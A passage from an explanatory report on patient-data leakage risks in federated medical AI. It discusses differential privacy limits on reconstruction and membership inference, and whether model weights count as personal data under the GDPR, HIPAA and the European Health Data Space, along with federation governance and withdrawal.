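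This imaginary attacker already has the image and only has to match it to the model, which Ziller and colleagues consider unrealistic. If the attacker instead lacks the image but has a method that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, the limit for the skin lesions at ε = 20 falls from 22% to 0.8%. At ε = 1 billion, the limit is still 100%, so any claim of protection at that level depends on the attacks the researchers tried. The study's 2023 preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*, acknowledges that future attacks could do better and warns against treating the results as permission to use any budget, however high.

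Much of the disagreement is about which threat matters. Ziller and colleagues tested reconstruction but not membership inference, arguing that an attacker who already has a patient's record learns little by finding out that a model was trained on it. This argument is less convincing for a federation that studies one disease, because membership reveals the diagnosis.

*SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* compares reconstruction with membership inference on artificial patient-style tables generated with differential privacy. Reconstruction stopped improving at fairly low privacy budgets (ε), whereas earlier research had found that membership inference against two of the generators kept getting stronger up to ε = 1,000. The paper stresses that the limit on reconstruction was measured in experiments and that differential privacy does not guarantee it. However, Cairney-Leeming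 and colleagues cite experiments in which budgets well above 1,000 protected against membership inference better than several informal defences did.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues also explain why reconstruction needs a larger budget. Membership is a single yes-or-no fact, while an image consists of thousands of values. They proved that no attacker can accurately reconstruct a record if ρ is far below the number of values in it, provided the values are sufficiently unpredictable. This holds even if the attacker knows every other record. For independent values that follow a bell curve, the attacker's average squared error is at least

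e^(−2ρ/d)

times the error from always guessing the mean, where d is the number of values. At ρ = 10, which corresponds to an ε of about 31 when δ is 1/100,000, the error for a record with 1,000 values stays at 98% or more of the error from guessing. For a record with ten values, the limit is only 14%.

They also showed that an attack on linear regression succeeds when ρ is far above d, and confirmed the pattern in tests on photographs. If the values depend on one another, as neighbouring pixels do, ρ should be compared with a number smaller than the number of pixels. At such high budgets ρ nearly equals ε, so an ε of a billion gives a ρ thousands of times larger than the number of values in a full-size colour photograph, which is 150,528. The theory therefore does not support the largest budgets that Ziller and colleagues tested, although their combiner did not know all the other records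 and their networks were far more complicated than linear regression.

A privacy budget that seems safe for scans could also be much too large for the many hospital models that use only a few measurements per patient. The Swedish heart study used ten measurements per person, so the gap between revealing that someone took part and revealing that person's record would be small.

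## What regulators and federation agreements say

Laws and contracts establish who is responsible for patients' data when something goes wrong, but they are not evidence of whether a model leaks that data. A hospital's legal duties still depend partly on the risk of leakage, because that risk determines whether the weights it sends out count as personal data.

### Whether weights are personal data

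The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly, and gives health data extra protection. If a hospital's model update is personal data, the hospital needs a legal basis for sending it, must tell patients who receives it, and faces restrictions on sending it outside the EU. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous updates.

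The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, addressed trained models in general in December 2024. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that a model is not always anonymous, even though it contains only numbers, because training data can remain "absorbed" in the weights and someone may be able to extract it.

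Under the board's test, a model is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract that person's data from the model itself, even as a probable guess, or obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider every method that the model's owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time, available technology and what else the attacker may know.

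The words "every person" make this a demanding test, because an attack that works on even one patient in 1,000 is enough to make the model personal data. The board also lists membership inference among the attacks to test for, so a failed attempt to reconstruct scans is not enough to pass the test.

Federated averaging produces three kinds of weights to which the test could apply.

| | Hospital's update | Running average | Final model |
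|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives it | The combiner | The combiner and every hospital | The hospitals, or anyone if they publish it |
| Whose patients are behind it | One hospital's | All hospitals' | All hospitals' |
| What helps an attacker | The starting weights, the hospital's name and its other updates | Averages from other rounds and the attacker's own contribution | Unlimited time, including for attacks not yet invented |

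An unprotected update is the least likely of the three to qualify as anonymous. The combiner knows which hospital sent it, and in the brain scan federation described earlier, membership inference worked at all four centres. A large hospital training a standard image network might have a better case, but it would need evidence from its own network and data. If the hospitals use secure aggregation, the question is whether the sum of their updates is anonymous.

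The running average could be anonymous in a federation of twenty hospitals but personal data in a federation of two, because each hospital can then work out the other's weights.

The EDPB accepts that regulators may ask for less testing of a final model that only employees can use than of a public one, which unknown people can attack with unknown methods. By that reasoning, regulators could expect more testing from the groups that published their COVID-19, brain tumour and heart models.

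Whether model updates count as personal data may also depend on who receives them. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data without names can be personal data for an organisation able to link them to people, but not for a recipient with no realistic way of doing so. Under this ruling, the updates might not be personal data for a neutral combiner that holds no patient records. A combiner inside a member hospital has a weaker case, since that hospital may have treated some of the same patients as the hospital sending the updates.

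AEPD and EDPS (2025), the data protection authorities for Spain and for the EU's own institutions, apply similar reasoning to federated learning in a joint paper. They advise against assuming that the exchanged weights or the resulting model are anonymous. Before it starts, a federation should assess both the local models its members will exchange and the final model. Pooled training requires an assessment of only the final model. They add that reconstructing training data is difficult, works for only a fraction of the data, and may be impossible in most cases. The paper describes the technology and does not set out EDPS policy.

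Some projects still assume that model updates contain no personal data. *Linking health data with trust* (2026), an article from the EU-funded heart disease project CVDLINK, says that updates "carry no personal information". The article recommends encrypting updates in transit and decrypting them on the server, which would let the combiner read them. It also recommends added noise and secure computation, which would be unnecessary if the updates contained nothing personal.

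### De-identified data in the United States

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), does not restrict the use of records that a hospital has properly de-identified. A hospital can de-identify records in two ways. It can remove 18 types of identifier, such as names, medical record numbers and exact dates, as long as it does not actually know that the remaining information could identify someone. Or it can have an expert determine and document that the risk of identification is very small.

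HIPAA's two de-identification methods, Safe Harbor and Expert Determination, suit records better than neural networks. A list of weights has no visible names or dates, but Safe Harbor also requires that the hospital not know the information could identify a patient. A hospital that had recovered a named patient's report from its own update could hardly claim not to know this. Expert Determination fits better because the expert can attack the model before deciding.

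Hospitals often de-identify records before training. *A Pragmatic Framework for Federated Learning Risk and Governance* (Bottomly, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) draws on a prototype network funded by the US National Cancer Institute and proposes rating a project's data and model separately as high or low risk. A research project that trains a limited-capacity model on de-identified clinical records is low risk on both scales and gets a quick review. A project that trains a large language model on health records and genomic data to support clinical decisions is high risk on both scales and must use homomorphic encryption, differential privacy or both.

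De-identifying the training records reduces the harm from reconstruction, since a recovered record would have no name attached, but it does little against membership inference by someone who already has the patient's record. In a federation with American and European members, records that pass the HIPAA checklist can also remain personal data under the GDPR, for instance if the hospital keeps a code linking them to patients.

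A newer US rule restricts access by certain countries, including China and Russia, to bulk health and genomic data, even when the data are de-identified. Bottomly and colleagues warn that a careless or dishonest project leader could train a large language model that memorises genomic data, which someone could then recover by prompting the model. The hospitals might then have broken the rule without transferring any records.

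### Who is responsible when the combiner supplies the code

The GDPR divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's instructions. A hospital is the controller of its own patient records whether or not it joins a federation. If several hospitals decide together what to train and how, they are joint controllers of the training.

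Whether the combiner's operator is a processor or a joint controller depends on what it decides. A software company that runs a training plan chosen by the hospitals is normally a processor, even if it writes the code, because processors may decide technical details. If the company chooses which disease to predict and which patients' records to use, or plans to sell the model, it is probably a joint controller. This can be true even if it never sees a patient record, since the Court of Justice held in 2018 that joint controllers need not all have access to the data. A member hospital that leads the project and hosts the server will usually be a joint controller too.

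*Technical and legal aspects of federated learning in bioinformatics* (Malpetti, Scutari and colleagues, 2025) describes a European pilot whose members cautiously treated the exchanged information as pseudonymised, meaning that it might still be linkable to a patient. They gave it the same protection as ordinary shared data. The hospitals were joint controllers, and each obtained approval from its ethics committee. The paper classes the organisations that run servers as processors. This classification fits a combiner that follows instructions, but not one that chooses the research question.

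These roles matter most after a leak. A patient can claim full compensation from any controller or processor responsible for the damage, and the one that pays can recover the others' shares from them. A processor that studies updates for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use and takes on a controller's liability. The EDPB advises organisations to settle their roles before training starts.

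If one hospital had no legal basis for using its records, the other members can also be affected, because the EDPB expects anyone who deploys the model to have checked for such problems. But if the model is truly anonymous, the earlier violation does not make its later use unlawful.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space regulation, in force since March 2025, will give researchers another route to hospital data. As adopted, most of its rules on research use apply from March 2029, but the rules for some types of data, including genomic data, apply from March 2031. Hospitals will have to make many kinds of health records available, and a public body in each country will decide which projects get a permit.

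Permit holders will analyse the records inside a secure computing environment and may take out only non-personal data. Whether model weights count as personal data therefore matters in practice. A federation training a model across secure environments in several countries would have to send weights out of each one in every round, and an update that counted as personal data could not leave as an ordinary download.

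The regulation also changes who is responsible. The hospital is the controller for handing over the records, the permit holder is the controller for analysing them, and the public body acts as the permit holder's processor in the secure environment. Hospitals can still form federations by contract, and then they divide responsibility as before.

*Federated analytics for non-communicable disease surveillance in the European health data space* (2026), a review of research on federated methods in public health, found relatively little work on how to run such systems for official use. It calls for common governance standards and better-tested methods.

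### What federations agree in practice

Detailed accounts of federation agreements are scarce. The University of Queensland's *New research reveals critical governance gaps in healthcare's AI revolution* (2025) reports, based on a review of 39 studies, that healthcare federations lack comprehensive governance frameworks. Another review, *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* (2026), found that only 16 of 38 studies discussed governance explicitly. Nine mentioned ethics review, mostly without explaining how to carry it out.

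Bottomly and colleagues give one of the more specific accounts, though two of the seven contributors work for NVIDIA, which makes the software they describe. One "prime site" sets up the network, runs the server and is responsible for the model. Every other site has its own administrator, who controls what the software may do there. A committee with members from the sites approves the system and certifies each model before training. Bottomly and colleagues suggest that the most experienced site lead these evaluations.

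Training code is a likely source of conflict. Researchers at the prime site want to send out new code whenever they need to, but administrators at other sites may see it as a threat to their patients' data. If the sites block custom code, the researchers have to wait for each administrator to install every change. If they allow it, an intruder at any site could read the code or alter it to extract data. Bottomly and colleagues recommend giving each person only the access their job requires, but they let the sites decide whether to allow custom code.

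Bottomly and colleagues want hospitals to vet the people in the most powerful roles on projects with high-risk data, including whoever sets up the server. They consider a malicious individual unlikely, though this is a judgement about co-workers rather than a measured risk, and they worry more about federations with outside organisations.

Ellrott and colleagues recommend a written federation agreement that covers:

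- who is a controller and who is a processor
- who may see the code, the descriptions of the data and the models
- how the members approve requests for access, and how quickly
- what happens when a patient or a hospital withdraws
- how members report an incident and return to an earlier version of the model

Their list omits how long the combiner may keep updates, which is a serious gap. If updates are personal data, the GDPR requires the combiner to delete them once it no longer needs them. In plain federated averaging, that is usually at the end of each round, and a contract should state this.

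Ellrott and colleagues also advise members to try to reconstruct protected information from their own system, and to repeat security tests as the software changes. This is the part of their advice that could produce evidence about leakage.

Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform separates running the network from approving research. According to the platform's *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action* (2026), a central hub checks users' identities and permissions, but each hospital decides whether a project may use its data. The hub receives table names, record counts and date ranges so that researchers can find suitable data. Even this information could be revealing if a table for a rare disease contained only one record. The platform's developers say that "federated architecture alone cannot guarantee privacy" and are testing its protections with partners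 across Canada. Testing does not by itself show that the protections work, but it is a better starting point than assuming that updates are harmless.

Members also have to agree on who owns the model. Malpetti and colleagues say that federations typically treat it as joint property and share any profits, and that a processor gets no automatic claim to it. They mention digital watermarks as a way to trace stolen models. The agreement should also settle what rights a hospital keeps if it leaves.

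### Withdrawing from a model that has already learned

A hospital can easily stop taking part in future rounds, but removing its past contributions is much harder. Subtracting its updates is not enough, because the other hospitals' later updates started from weights that it had influenced. Suppose a hospital joins in round 40 of 100 and withdraws at the end. To remove its influence completely, the others would have to go back to the model from round 39 and repeat 61 rounds without it. If it had joined in round 1, they would have to repeat all 100.

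Ellrott and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what triggers the removal of a contribution, choosing a removal method, and testing a return to a saved model. Quicker methods try to remove a contribution without full retraining, but some need the old updates. Keeping those updates makes withdrawal easier but gives an honest-but-curious combiner more to study. Saving only the averages is a reasonable compromise, though it means more retraining.

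For individual patients, Malpetti and colleagues describe a more limited remedy, removing the person's record from future analyses. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier training unlawful. If the model counts as personal data, a patient might also ask for deletion, but the law allows exceptions for research. Similarly, a patient who opts out under the European Health Data Space is excluded only from projects approved afterwards.

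Ellrott and colleagues say consent forms should explain federated learning, with its risks and benefits, in plain language. An honest form would have to tell patients, before they agree, that withdrawing from the study may not remove their data's influence on the model.

### Data minimisation or a substitute for testing

There is a good legal argument for federated learning. The GDPR requires organisations to use no more personal data than they need, and sending weights exposes far less than sending records. AEPD and EDPS add that a single breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data, and that keeping records local can help a project show that its use of sensitive data is proportionate. Both points should make approval easier. However, hospitals still train on just as many records, even though they share less data.

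Malpetti and colleagues argue that many published attacks depend on unrealistic assumptions. They say the information exchanged for simpler models trained on many patients may reveal no more than the summary tables researchers routinely publish. Even so, they recommend a data-sharing agreement in case an attack succeeds.

Critics object that institutions ask no further questions once they know that records are stored locally. *Dissolution of Continuity of Ethical Governance in Data Science Health Research* (2026) calls the claim that data never move a trap, because it can lead hospitals to overlook that they are using records for a new purpose, that a model may reveal its training data, and that nobody has planned for a site's withdrawal. Canada Healthwatch's *Health data sharing across provinces is the cornerstone of the government's new AI strategy* (2026), an opinion article, argues that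 a country hoping to lead in health AI should also lead in showing that its privacy methods work.

The two positions are partly compatible, since federated learning can be the less intrusive choice and still leak patient data. They differ on whether a hospital may rely on general arguments about how hard attacks are or must test its own system. The EDPB sides with the critics, who say it must test. It expects an organisation that calls its model anonymous to document the attacks it tried, who ran them and what they found, and it treats a successful defence as evidence of protection only against the attacks tested. If the documents do not support the claim, a regulator can find that the hospital has failed its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a patient's record.
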